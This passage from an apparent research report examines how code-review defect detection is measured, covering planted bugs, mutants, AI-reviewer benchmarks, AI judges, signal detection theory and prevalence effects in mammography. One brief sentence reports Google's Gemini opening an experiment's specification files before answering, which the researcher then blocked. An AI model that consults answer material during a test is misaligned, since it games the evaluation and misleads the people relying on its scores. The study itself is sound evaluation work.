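In Andrews (2005), hand-planted faults seemed harder for automated tests to detect than real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) warns, based on this line of research, that hand-planted faults can make a set of tests look worse at finding faults than it is. However, both works concern tests that run the program. A person reading the code may immediately see a bug that few test runs trigger, and may overlook one that crashes the program every time.

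Planted bugs can be harder or easier for reviewers to find than natural ones. The bugs that contractors inserted for McAleese and colleagues, partly to fool an AI, were harder for people to find than natural bugs. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted five textbook errors in short Python functions, such as a leap-year calculation without the special rule for century years. Anthropic's Claude reported all five in each of five runs. Because the difficulty depends on who plants the bugs and why, researchers can't apply a standard correction to scores on planted bugs.

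Planted defects can also come with clues. In a second experiment, Zietsman planted bugs that broke industry-specific rules, such as how an insurer charges for part of a year. The description at the top of each function stated the rule, so Claude only had to notice that the code and the description disagreed. Zietsman replaced the descriptions with neutral ones and reran the experiment. In a third experiment, one function still loaded a date tool it no longer used. Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, reported the bug in all five runs with this leftover line and in two of five after Zietsman removed it. Google's Gemini tool opened the experiment's specification files before answering, so Zietsman reran it without access to them.

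Real code, like code with planted bugs, contains leftover lines and helpful descriptions that can help reviewers find bugs. These clues distort a test score if they accompany planted bugs more often than real ones. To check for this, researchers could first ask reviewers to guess which functions someone has tampered with, and only then have them look for particular bugs.

### Defects generated by rule

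A mutant is a copy of a program with one small artificial fault. Software creates the fault by applying a fixed rule, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or deleting a statement. Mutants are therefore easy to produce in large numbers, and the faults don't depend on a researcher's judgment. Software-testing researchers judge a test suite (a collection of automated tests) by its mutation score, which is the percentage of mutants it detects.

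Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked whether this score reflects how well a test suite detects real faults. They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared two versions of the developers' own test suite that differed only by a test that exposes the fault. If mutants can stand in for the fault, the extra test should also detect additional mutants, and it did for 73 percent of the faults.

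The researchers then examined the other 95 faults by hand. For 32 of them, a stronger or new rule could have generated a suitable mutant. In one of these, a developer had searched a name for its first dot instead of its last. The researchers found no obvious rule for the remaining 63 and concluded that results obtained with mutants do not generalise to such faults.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and found a statistically significant correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults, regardless of how much of the program a suite ran. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that the earlier study had not held the number of tests in a suite fixed. A larger suite detects more mutants and more real faults because it contains more tests. Most correlations were between 0.35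 and 0.75 when Papadakis and colleagues compared suites of different sizes, but the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when the suites were the same size.

One reason for the weak correlation is that most mutants do not behave much like any given fault. Papadakis and colleagues scored how closely each mutant's behaviour matched the real fault's, from 0 to 1, and only about 1 percent of mutants scored above 0.5. Most faults, however, had at least one mutant that imitated them very well. Among suites of equal size, the top tenth by mutation score were more likely to detect the real fault than randomly chosen suites. The average improvement was 11 percentage points for the Java programs and 46 for the C programs, counting only faults where the difference was statistically significant. The difference was not significant for 93 of the 231 Java faults.

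These results support using mutants to improve a test suite. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Fraser and Just, 2021) adds evidence from almost 15 million mutants that developers who see undetected mutants write more and better tests. The case for using mutants to measure a suite's quality is weaker, because a difference in mutation score between two suites of the same size is weak evidence of a difference in how well they detect real faults. The strength of that case may also vary by field. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that nobody had yet systematically compared mutants with real faults in deep-learning programs.

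None of these studies involved a person reading code. A mutant and a real fault may cause the same test to fail but look very different to a reader. To justify using mutants in a study of review, researchers would have to give the same reviewers both mutants and real defects and see whether the scores agree. They would also need to hold reading time and the number of comments fixed, as the counterparts of suite size. Someone who comments on everything will find more of both kinds of defect without being a better judge of code.

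Researchers would also have to remove mutants that don't change what the program does. Papadakis and colleagues note that people have to identify these by hand, because no general procedure can. If such a mutant stayed in the answer key, a reviewer who correctly passed it would be marked as having missed a defect.

### What past reviewers wrote

Another kind of answer key uses the comments that human reviewers made on real changes. An AI reviews an old change, and researchers count how many of the reviewers' points it also raises. Early benchmarks measured this by overlap in wording. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, object that such scores reward similarity to the reference text instead of defect detection.

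Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, argue that unfiltered human comments make a poor answer key even when a scorer compares their meaning. Some comments are nitpicks that code authors accept to avoid conflict, and reviewers also miss defects. If an AI finds a serious bug that every reviewer overlooked in 2019, a key built from their comments treats the finding as an error. The benchmark c-CRAB turns human comments into executable tests and checks whether a second AI, given the first AI's review, can write a fix that passes them. Scoring then no longer depends on wording, but the tests still cover only what the original reviewers noticed.

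A score on such a key measures agreement with past reviewers, and so does the earlier finding that ChatGPT raised only 10 percent of human reviewers' points. Agreement may be worth measuring, for example if a company wants an AI to write the comments its staff would have written. But it is a poor measure of how many defects the AI can find, and an even poorer measure of what the AI adds to a human review.

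### How CRBugBench mined real bugs

CRBugBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, contains 1,000 review tasks from 98 popular GitHub projects. Half involve a bug that a reviewer pointed out before developers merged the change. The rest involve a bug that reviewers let through and developers found and fixed after the merge.

| Stage | Bugs caught before merge | Bugs found after merge |
|---|---|---|
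| Raw material | 1,436,120 review threads | 195,075 changes that look like fixes |
| After simple rules | 472,039 threads | 57,725 fixes linked to a proper bug report |
| After sampling and an AI filter | 865 bugs | 10,784 fixes |
| After tracing each bug to an earlier change | not needed | 8,846 pairs |
| After keeping the clearest 12 per project | not needed | 1,168 pairs |
| After an AI check of the tracing | not needed | 736 pairs |
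| After screening the bug reports | not needed | 689 pairs |
| Final sample | 500 tasks | 500 tasks |

For the first half, the researchers discarded threads that were very short, came from bots or from the change's own author, or contained a rejected comment. They sampled up to 90 threads per project, spread over its history, and had an AI remove comments that weren't about bugs, such as those about style or naming.

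For the second half, the researchers worked backwards from the lines that developers altered to fix each bug. They used a method called SZZ to find the earlier change that had last touched those lines, and treated it as the one that introduced the bug. This can pick out the wrong change, for example if somebody renamed a variable on the line a year after the bug appeared. The researchers therefore kept the pairs of fix and earlier change in which one earlier change accounted for the largest share of the altered lines, and had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether that change caused the bug. Fixes that only add lines leave no old line to trace, so bugs of omission, such as a forgotten check, are probably underrepresented.

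Yang and colleagues then checked whether each of 40 randomly chosen bugs was a concrete defect that a reviewer could have detected from the available context. They judged 37 valid, or 92.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 80 to 97 percent. Invalid bugs limit the score an AI can realistically reach. If 7.5 percent of tasks have no findable bug and an AI gets no credit for them, a score of 72 percent on all tasks corresponds to 78 percent on the valid ones.

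This check covers only bugs that survived the filters, so it can't measure how many valid bugs the filters removed. If an AI discards valid bugs because it doesn't recognise them, the remaining answer key will be easier for similar AIs. The Claude model that checked the tracing was also one of the reviewers tested.

### What humans noticed is easier for an AI to find

In each task, an AI reviewer received the project as it stood before the change, the change, and its title and description. Nobody told the reviewer that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three AI judges voted on whether any finding matched the known bug. The main score is recall within five comments, the share of tasks in which at least one of the first five findings matched.

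| AI reviewer | Comments per review (before / after merge) | Match in first comment | Match within five comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 45.4% / 27.0% | 59.1% / 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.7 / 3.6 | 43.5% / 29.6% | 65.6% / 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 48.3% / 36.2% | 79.6% / 64.2% |

Claude Opus 5, the best-performing model, found 79.6 percent of the bugs that humans had caught before merge and 64.2 percent of those found afterwards. All ten models in the comparison did worse on the second group, by 15 to 23 percentage points. A benchmark built only from review comments would therefore have overstated how well these models find the bugs that human reviewers let through, which are the ones a second reviewer is most useful for.

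Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For bugs caught before merge, the AI reviewed the version that the human had commented on, which may have been a rough draft. For bugs found later, it reviewed the final version. Tracing errors affect only this second group, and if a bug is traced to the wrong change, the AI will usually be scored as having missed it. A review comment also tends to describe the faulty code, while a bug report may describe only what the user saw, which makes it harder to tell whether the AI found the same bug.

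Even the second group contains only escaped defects that somebody noticed, reported in at least 80 characters and got fixed. It excludes bugs that have never surfaced, and estimating their number is a problem for field studies. If bugs that stay hidden from people longer are also harder for an AI to find, 64.2 percent is still too high an estimate for all the defects that review misses. That extrapolation is plausible but untested, and bugs that stay hidden only because nobody uses the feature may be easy to see in the code.

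Yang and colleagues also give a human score of 50 percent and estimate that humans and the best AI together could catch 82.1 percent of the bugs. As they acknowledge, the human score follows from how they built the benchmark, since reviewers had caught the bug in half of the tasks and missed it in the other half. The combined estimate adds the AI's successes on the missed half: 50 + 0.5 × 64.2 = 82.1. It assumes that people would still find everything they found without the AI and would accept every correct comment. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers with GPT-4's comments finished at the bottom of the range that this kind of addition allows.

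The same construction affects another comparison, in which Yang and colleagues report that humans are better than AIs at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs. In their data, a human counts as having caught a problem if it came from a review comment and as having missed it if it came from a later bug report. Users rarely file reports about code that is hard to maintain, so maintainability problems will mostly count as caught by humans, regardless of how good reviewers are at catching them.

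### More comments or better review?

Every CRBugBench task contains a known bug, and the researchers did not count how many of a model's other comments were wrong. The benchmark therefore has no false-alarm rate, and a model can raise its score by making more comments.

The limit of five comments only partly reduces the advantage of writing more comments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about two comments per review, while Claude Opus 5 wrote about six. If only the first comment counts, Opus 5 leads by 3 points on bugs caught before merge and by 9 points on bugs found after merge. If the first five count, it leads by 20 and 28 points, respectively.

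An experiment with the instructions supports the same conclusion. The standard instructions encouraged the AI to report only important findings. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to be comprehensive, it wrote 4.4 comments instead of 2.7 on the first group of bugs and 5.0 instead of 2.8 on the second. Recall within five comments rose by about 6 points in both groups, although the model had not changed. Either a lower response criterion or a more thorough search would produce this result. The extra comments may have been excellent, but to find out, researchers would need to add changes with no known bug and have people check a sample of the comments.

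The scores also describe an AI working alone. In the earlier formula for assisted review, CRBugBench estimates only *c*, the share of defects that the AI's comments name. It does not measure what people do with those comments. The researchers measured an increase in *c* from 0.48 to 0.72 between February and July 2026, which could help assisted reviewers find more defects, but the scores do not show how many more they would find.

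### Public projects and a company's own code

Yang and colleagues applied the same method to two very large private code collections at one company and created another 800 tasks. Performance fell by up to 25.5%. They do not say whether this is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points, but they probably mean points, because other changes they report the same way, such as a 5.8% gain from a more thorough prompt, match point differences in their tables. With a fall of 25.5 points, a model that finds 70 percent of the bugs in public projects would find 44.5 percent in the company's code. If the fall were relative, it would find 52 percent.

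The public projects and the company's code contain different kinds of bugs. A reader could see 46.1 percent of the bugs in the public projects from the changed lines alone, compared with 22.8 percent in the company's code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. With other factors held fixed, the odds that an AI found a bug were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the changed lines, which is roughly the difference between finding 80 percent of bugs and finding 60 percent.

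Even so, the researchers calculate that visibility explains only 20 percent of the gap. The change in the mix of bugs lowers a model's score only slightly. For example, a model that finds 80 percent of visible bugs and 60 percent of the others would score 69 percent on the public mix and 65 percent on the company's.

Most of the fall must therefore have other causes. The company's code may require specialist knowledge that is rare in training data. The models may also have memorized bugs and fixes from some of the public projects, which have been online for years, while the private code was certainly not in their training data. Memorized fixes would make the public tasks irrelevantly easy, in Messick's sense. A company choosing a tool can supply missing knowledge by giving the AI documentation, but if memorization inflated the public scores, they were never a good guide to performance on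 the company's own code.

### A narrower name for the score

Pereira and colleagues, at the software company Nutanix, call their main measure the known-defect detection rate. CR-Bench-v2 has one known defect per change. Let *dᵢ* be 1 if at least one comment identifies the known defect in change *i*, and 0 otherwise. With *B* changes, the rate is

(*d₁* + *d₂* + … + *d_B*) / *B*

The rate counts only known defects, and a change may contain others that nobody has labelled. If an AI correctly reports one of these, the comment counts as a valid suggestion but does not raise the rate. A score of 33 percent therefore means that the AI found the known defect in a third of the changes, not that it missed two thirds of all defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found the known defect in only 8.1 percent of changes, yet on average the AI judges rated 78 percent of its comments useful.

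Pereira and colleagues started from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and fixes from open-source Python projects. They used an AI to remove cases it classified as not preventable by careful review, and kept only bugs they could trace to a single earlier change. This left 174 of the 500 cases in the human-checked part of SWE-bench, 63 of them from one project, the web framework Django. Only seven of the 174 involved requirements or missing features, so the score hardly measures how well reviewers catch those problems.

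The best systems that Pereira and colleagues built found about a third of the known defects, while Claude Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the escaped bugs on CRBugBench. The benchmarks use different bugs, models and judges. The reviewers in CRBugBench could also run code and search the project, which Pereira and colleagues' systems could not do. Both scores are detection rates for mined defects, but we can learn almost nothing about progress by comparing them.

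Pereira and colleagues tested construct validity by checking whether their benchmark reproduces two patterns from earlier research: stronger models do better, and so do models that revise their own reviews. It reproduced both. This is reasonable evidence of the kind Cronbach and Meehl recommended, but the second pattern could also have another explanation. Models revising a review were instructed to add missed bugs and to keep a comment when in doubt, so they may have hit more known defects merely because they became more willing to report.

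### When an AI marks the test

When there are thousands of comments, researchers usually have another AI decide whether each one identifies the known bug. Pereira and colleagues had three AI judges mark the same comments independently. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models that had revised their own reviews.

| Reviewer and measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge |
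|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, known defects found | 32.2% | 34.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, known defects found | 28.2% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.2, useful comments | 89.5% | 99.4% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, useful comments | 78.5% | 97.5% | 41.7% |

GPT-5.2 found more defects than GPT-5-mini when Claude was the judge, but fewer with either of the other judges. The differences are small relative to the uncertainty from a sample of 174 cases, so the results don't establish which model is better. But a researcher who had used a single judge might have published a ranking without learning that it depended on the choice of judge. Judgements of usefulness varied far more, ranging from 42 to 98 percent for the same GPT-5-mini comments.

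The judge's instructions also affected the score. Pereira and colleagues wrote balanced, strict and lenient versions. When GPT-5.4 marked GPT-5.2's first-draft reviews, the known-defect detection rate was 31.0 percent with the balanced instructions, 24.7 percent with the strict ones and 23.6 percent with the lenient ones. The lenient instructions produced the lowest score, so researchers can't assume that the wording of a prompt determines how strict the judge will be.

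Three expert developers labelled 60 of the comments as identifying the known bug, making another valid point, or being noise. Claude agreed with their majority on 71.7 percent, which is within the range of agreement between pairs of experts (48 to 75 percent).

Yang and colleagues report much better agreement for CRBugBench. On 40 samples, the majority vote of their three AI judges agreed with the researchers' own labels with a kappa of 0.89. If matches and non-matches were about equally common, that means roughly two disagreements. Part of the difference arises because their judges only had to decide whether a finding matched the known bug, while those in CR-Bench-v2 also had to separate useful comments from noise, which is more subjective. The statistics also differ, since kappa corrects for chance agreement and the 71.7 percent does not.

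A check of forty samples is also small, and an average can hide a bias for or against particular systems. If a judge scores long explanations more highly, it may mark one model's comments accurately but overrate another's. The CRBugBench judges agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.95), but judges that share a bias would also agree. For a study of assisted review, the most useful check would compare AI and human marks separately for assisted and unaided reviewers.

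### How one average hides the mix

Zietsman's third experiment shows that an average may reveal little about individual defects. Four AI tools reviewed five functions, each with one planted bug that broke a published rule of some trade. Each tool reviewed each function five times without seeing the rule.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
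| Start of the day in gas trading | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity billing | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 80% | 28% |

Claude averaged 60 percent because it always found three of the bugs and never found the other two. It averaged 100 percent on the textbook errors and 76 percent on the second experiment's trade rules. In that experiment, Claude always found three bugs that left some trace in the code, such as a suspicious fixed number. It never found one in which the code estimated interest rates linearly, although the bond market's convention is logarithmic. Nothing in the code looked wrong, and all five reviews raised an irrelevant concern about sorting and declared the method correct.

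Zietsman calls these results directional. He chose the bugs to test a hypothesis about hidden rules, and five runs on one function don't test five different bugs. He also ran executable specifications (automated checks of the required behaviour), which caught every bug. But he had written each check with the planted bug in mind, so the perfect score doesn't show what ordinary specifications would catch. The experiments are more useful for showing how much an average score depends on the choice of bugs. By changing the number of hidden rules, he could have given the same tool almost any score from 0 to 100 percent.

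The same applies to a human reviewer. Suppose that Reviewer A finds 90 percent of easy defects and 20 percent of hard ones, and Reviewer B finds 70 percent and 50 percent. If a share *w* of the test's defects is easy, the expected detection rate is

*w* × (rate on easy defects) + (1 − *w*) × (rate on hard defects)

| | 8 easy and 2 hard defects | 2 easy and 8 hard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 76% | 34% |
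| Reviewer B | 66% | 54% |

Reviewer A's score falls by 42 points from the first test to the second, although A's ability is the same in both. The reviewers' ranking also reverses. If A is a person working without AI and B is the same person with an AI's help, the AI appears harmful on the first test and very helpful on the second.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by reporting a separate detection rate for each kind of defect. A company could then weight the rates by its own mix of defects instead of the benchmark's. Researchers should also separate the rates by severity, because a simple count gives a misleading error message the same weight as lost data. In CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5.2 found 46 percent of high-severity defects and 27 percent of medium-severity ones after revising its reviews, so its overall score of 33 percent understates its performance on high-severity defects.

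Reporting separate rates requires more defects in the test. Pereira and colleagues drew no conclusions about four of their groups because each had fewer than ten defects. A company also has to know its own mix of defects, but its bug tracker lists only those that somebody has found. If hard defects are more likely to stay hidden, weights taken from the tracker will make *w* too large and favour Reviewer A.

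## Why do reviewers catch different shares of defects in a test and at work?

Even a test with the right mix of defects can mislead, because people may catch a defect in a test and miss the same one at work. Radiologists at a large American teaching hospital missed 12 percent of a set of breast cancers when they read the scans in a laboratory. When the same scans appeared among the hospital's routine cases, radiologists missed 30 percent.

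A gap like this can arise because reviewers become worse at telling defective items from sound ones, or because they demand more evidence before reporting a defect. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions made on uncertain evidence, has a separate measure for each.

### Discriminability and response criterion

Suppose every function a reviewer reads leaves an impression of how suspicious it is. Most sound functions look harmless, though a few look odd. Defective functions vary too, but look more suspicious on average. The simplest version of the theory uses two bell curves of equal width to represent how suspicious the functions in each group look. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's discriminability, written *d′* ("d prime"). It is zero for a reviewer who cannot tell the two groups apart.

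The reviewer reports every function that looks more suspicious than some threshold, called the response criterion, *c*. The criterion is zero when it lies halfway between the two curves, positive for a cautious reviewer and negative for one who reports readily.

Researchers can't observe impressions, but they can calculate both quantities from the detection rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of sound items that the reviewer reports:

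*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Rearranging the formulas gives *H* = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*), where Φ reverses z. The detection rate *H* therefore depends on both *d′* and *c*, and *H* alone is not enough to determine either one.

In the invented ten-bug example, the unaided reviewer detected 50 percent of the bugs, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, which gives a *d′* of 1.28 and a *c* of 0.64. With AI comments, the rates were 70 and 20 percent, so *d′* was 1.37 and *c* was 0.16. Discriminability (*d′*) hardly changed, but the criterion (*c*) fell. If the unaided reviewer had lowered their criterion until false alarms reached 20 percent, with no change in *d′*, they would have found 67 percent of the bugs. A greater readiness to report could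 therefore account for about 17 of the 20 percentage points gained with the AI.

A change of criterion moves a reviewer along one ROC curve, while a change in discriminability moves them to a different curve. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defective item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. The AUC equals Φ(*d′*/√2) if the two bell curves have equal width.

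Researchers need results at several criteria to draw the curve without relying on that assumption. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists several ways to get them. Researchers can pay people differently for hits and false alarms, or instruct them to be more or less cautious. The easiest way is to ask how confident people are in each decision, since a six-level scale provides five points on the curve. A study of code review could ask for a confidence rating on every function, including those the reviewer didn't comment on.

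### One hundred mammograms, read at work and in a laboratory

The radiologists' results come from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). The researchers chose 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), 50 of which showed cancer. Some of these cancers had been found at screening and confirmed by biopsy. A radiologist had passed the others as normal, but the cancer was visible in hindsight. The other 50 mammograms came from women with no evidence of cancer for at least two more years.

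Over nine months, the researchers inserted these mammograms into the hospital's screening workflow under fictitious names. Each case went to one of the hospital's 14 radiologists, who had 5 to 30 years' experience. The insertions raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. All 14 radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case as unusual. The system identified a case as part of the study only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report.

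Nine months after the last insertion, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, in one session of about three hours. They knew they were in a study, and half the cases showed cancer. In both settings, they decided whether to recommend further examination and marked any suspicious spot.

| | At work, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
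| False alarms on normal mammograms | 20% | 27% |
| Discriminability, *d′* | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Response criterion, *c* | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Evans and colleagues reported the error rates but not *d′* or *c*, so the values in the table come from applying the formulas above to their pooled rates. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not.

At work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, so they were clearly visible to experts. Each of the other eight was found by at least one laboratory reader, but this is weaker evidence that they were visible, because six people had a chance to find each cancer in the laboratory and only one person had examined it at work.

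The criterion for reporting a cancer became stricter at work, as expected when cancers are rare, but discriminability also seems to have fallen. If only the criterion had changed, by enough to reduce false alarms from 27 to 20 percent, misses would have risen from 12 to about 17 percent. The remaining 13 points of the increase in misses would then come from lower discriminability. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, also interpret these data as showing a lower *d′* at low prevalence.

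The fall in *d′* is uncertain, however. There were only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, and the standard error of the 0.42 difference is about 0.3 by a rough calculation that treats every reading as independent. Pooling readers could also account for some of the difference. If two readers have the same *d′* but one reports much more readily than the other, a *d′* calculated from their combined rates will be too low, and the work figures combine 14 readers while the laboratory figures combine six.

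In this study, the radiologists also read mammograms with marks from computer-aided detection, an older technology that highlights suspicious spots. The study had no condition without the marks, so it doesn't show whether they helped. It does show that assisted reviewers can perform quite differently in a test and at work.

### Was prevalence the cause?

The two readings that Evans and colleagues compared differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, a radiologist's decision could not affect a patient, everyone knew it was a study, and the cases came in one long session. The researchers explain that the ideal experiment is impossible. If they had raised prevalence in the clinic to even 10 percent, the radiologists would have noticed immediately. If they had lowered it to nearly 1 percent in the laboratory, the radiologists would have had to read thousands of normal mammograms.

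Memory probably wasn't responsible, because the pattern held when the researchers removed every laboratory reading of a case that the same radiologist had already seen at work. The pattern also held when they compared only the six radiologists who took part in both settings, who had read 41 percent of the inserted cases. They also doubt that motivation explains the gap, since people should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out interruptions, fatigue or the pressure to get through a day's list, any of which could lower discriminability at work.

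In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), by contrast, nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory, including some that they had previously read in the clinic. They performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic. Comparisons with original clinical decisions can favour the clinic, because a cancer that a radiologist caught at work is more likely to enter the records, and hence the test, than one that nobody noticed. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by having radiologists read every case afresh at work. Together, the two results are a good reason not to assume that people always do better when they know they are being tested.

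Experiments that keep the setting the same are better evidence about prevalence itself. *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 14 readers interpreted images at five levels of prevalence. The earlier experiment had detected no effect of prevalence on the AUC. According to Evans and colleagues, the reanalysis found that confidence ratings changed with prevalence, in a way consistent with a shift in criterion.

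*Impact of prevalence and case distribution in lab-based diagnostic imaging studies* (2019) reports a similar pattern from five studies of mammography, each with 20 radiologists. As prevalence rose, sensitivity increased and specificity decreased, while the AUC never differed by more than 0.02. The *d′* values calculated from Evans and colleagues' data correspond to AUCs of about 0.83 at work and 0.90 in the laboratory. A difference of 0.06 or more is hard to attribute to prevalence alone if changing prevalence in the laboratory moves the AUC by at most 0.02. Rarity probably made Evans and colleagues' radiologists more cautious, and something else about daily work, or chance, probably accounts for much of the rest of the difference.

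Laboratory studies of radiologists rarely use a prevalence close to that of real screening. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes how his group got around this by having non-experts search for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays, which let the researchers run 2,000 trials at 2 percent prevalence and a few hundred at 50 percent. Misses rose and false alarms fell at the lower prevalence. Wolfe considers a shift in criterion, meaning that participants became less willing to report a target, an important but incomplete explanation.

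People may also stop searching sooner when they expect fewer defects. *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* describes an experiment in which 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen were abnormal, but before each reading the researchers told some readers a different number. These expectations did not significantly affect performance as measured by ROC analysis, but they did affect how long people looked. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* uses viewing times from two such experiments. Readers spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected 30 percent of the images to be abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73 percent.

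Low prevalence could reduce discriminability by leading reviewers to stop searching early. If a reviewer never looks at the defect, it cannot make the item seem suspicious. In the chest X-ray experiment, the extra time apparently brought little benefit, but readers had only a single image to search. Reviewers who stop halfway through a long code change could miss more.

The prevalence effect also occurs outside medicine. In *You shall not pass*, a series of experiments on spotting fake identity documents, participants missed more mismatches between faces when mismatches were rare. Prevalence again affected the criterion much more than discriminability. But Levari's earlier research found the opposite result in a simple categorisation task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) discuss that task in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* and conclude that the effect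 depends on feedback. Code reviewers often learn nothing about the bugs they missed, so even the direction of the effect needs checking in code review.

### Most alarms are wrong when defects are rare

Reviewers have a sensible reason to become more cautious when defects are rare. Let *p* be the prevalence. The share of alarms that are correct, or precision, is

*pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

The table applies this formula to 10,000 items, with a detection rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. These are the assisted reviewer's rates in the ten-bug example, and they happen to match those of Evans and colleagues' radiologists at work.

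| Prevalence | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 1,000 | 78% |
| 10% | 700 | 1,800 | 28% |
| 1% | 70 | 1,980 | 3.4% |
| 0.3% | 21 | 1,994 | 1.0% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and cautious in every row. In a typical laboratory test, almost four in five alarms are correct, but in real screening about one in a hundred would be.

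A reviewer could try to restore precision by demanding more evidence, but would then miss many more defects. Suppose that defects fall from 10 to 1 percent of items and the reviewer wants 28 percent of alarms to be correct, as before. With the same discriminability, they would have to raise their criterion until they found only about 5 percent of the defects instead of 70 percent. Few reviewers would go that far, and radiologists accept many false alarms because a missed cancer is so serious. But a programmer whose last 20 objections were all groundless has good reason not to raise the next one.

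By the same arithmetic, if an AI comments on 70 percent of defective functions and 20 percent of sound ones, about 29 of every 30 comments are wrong at a prevalence of 1 percent. Developers may then start to dismiss comments without checking them. The share of correct comments they keep (*a* in the earlier formula for assisted review) would be lower at work than in the test, so the AI would add less to the catch rate. But if rarity makes unaided reviewers miss more defects, a good AI could raise the catch rate more at work than it did in the test. Knowing how prevalence affects unaided reviewers is therefore not enough to infer how it affects the benefit of the AI.

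Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, make similar calculations for tests of latent tuberculosis, varying prevalence for given values of sensitivity and specificity. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change, because the mix of cases can differ between settings. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a population in which an underlying risk factor becomes less severe while the threshold for disease stays the same. As prevalence falls, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, each by about 30 percent. A diagnostic procedure developed for patients doctors already suspect of having a disease will therefore typically detect a smaller share of cases when used to screen the general population.

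Something similar could happen in a software company with good automated tests. The tests remove the obvious bugs before review, which lowers the prevalence of bugs and leaves the subtler ones. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share even if rarity had no effect on their behaviour. A difference in subtlety cannot explain Evans and colleagues' result, because the same mammograms appeared in both settings.

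### Inserting extra defects to keep reviewers alert

If people miss defects because defects are rare, an organisation could insert artificial ones into everyday work. Psychologists call such items catch trials. Chen and Howe tested this idea in two laboratory experiments, hoping to improve on the procedure of a breast-screening service in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements.

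The participants, mostly undergraduates, searched noisy images for a target that appeared in 4 percent of them. In one condition, they followed the Australian procedure, in which two people read each image. In the other, only one person did. This halved the number of ordinary images per person and made room for many extra images that all contained a target, raising prevalence to 44 percent. The researchers told participants about the extra images and gave feedback on them, but scored only the ordinary ones.

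In the first experiment, the target was a letter T and the distractor was a similar-looking L. The odds were about 9 to 1 that catch trials increased hits, about 6 to 1 that they increased false alarms, and about 3 to 1 that they improved *d′*. The second experiment used blurred discs designed to look like tumours, which were harder to distinguish from the background. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and the odds that *d′* had improved were slightly worse than even. Participants had become more willing to report a target without getting better at telling targets from noise. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

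The comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence, because the rules for combining judgements also differed. With catch trials, an alarm was kept if either of two later reviewers agreed with the first reader. In the Australian procedure, a disputed alarm had only one more chance to be confirmed. The more lenient rule used with catch trials could have produced some of the additional hits and false alarms.

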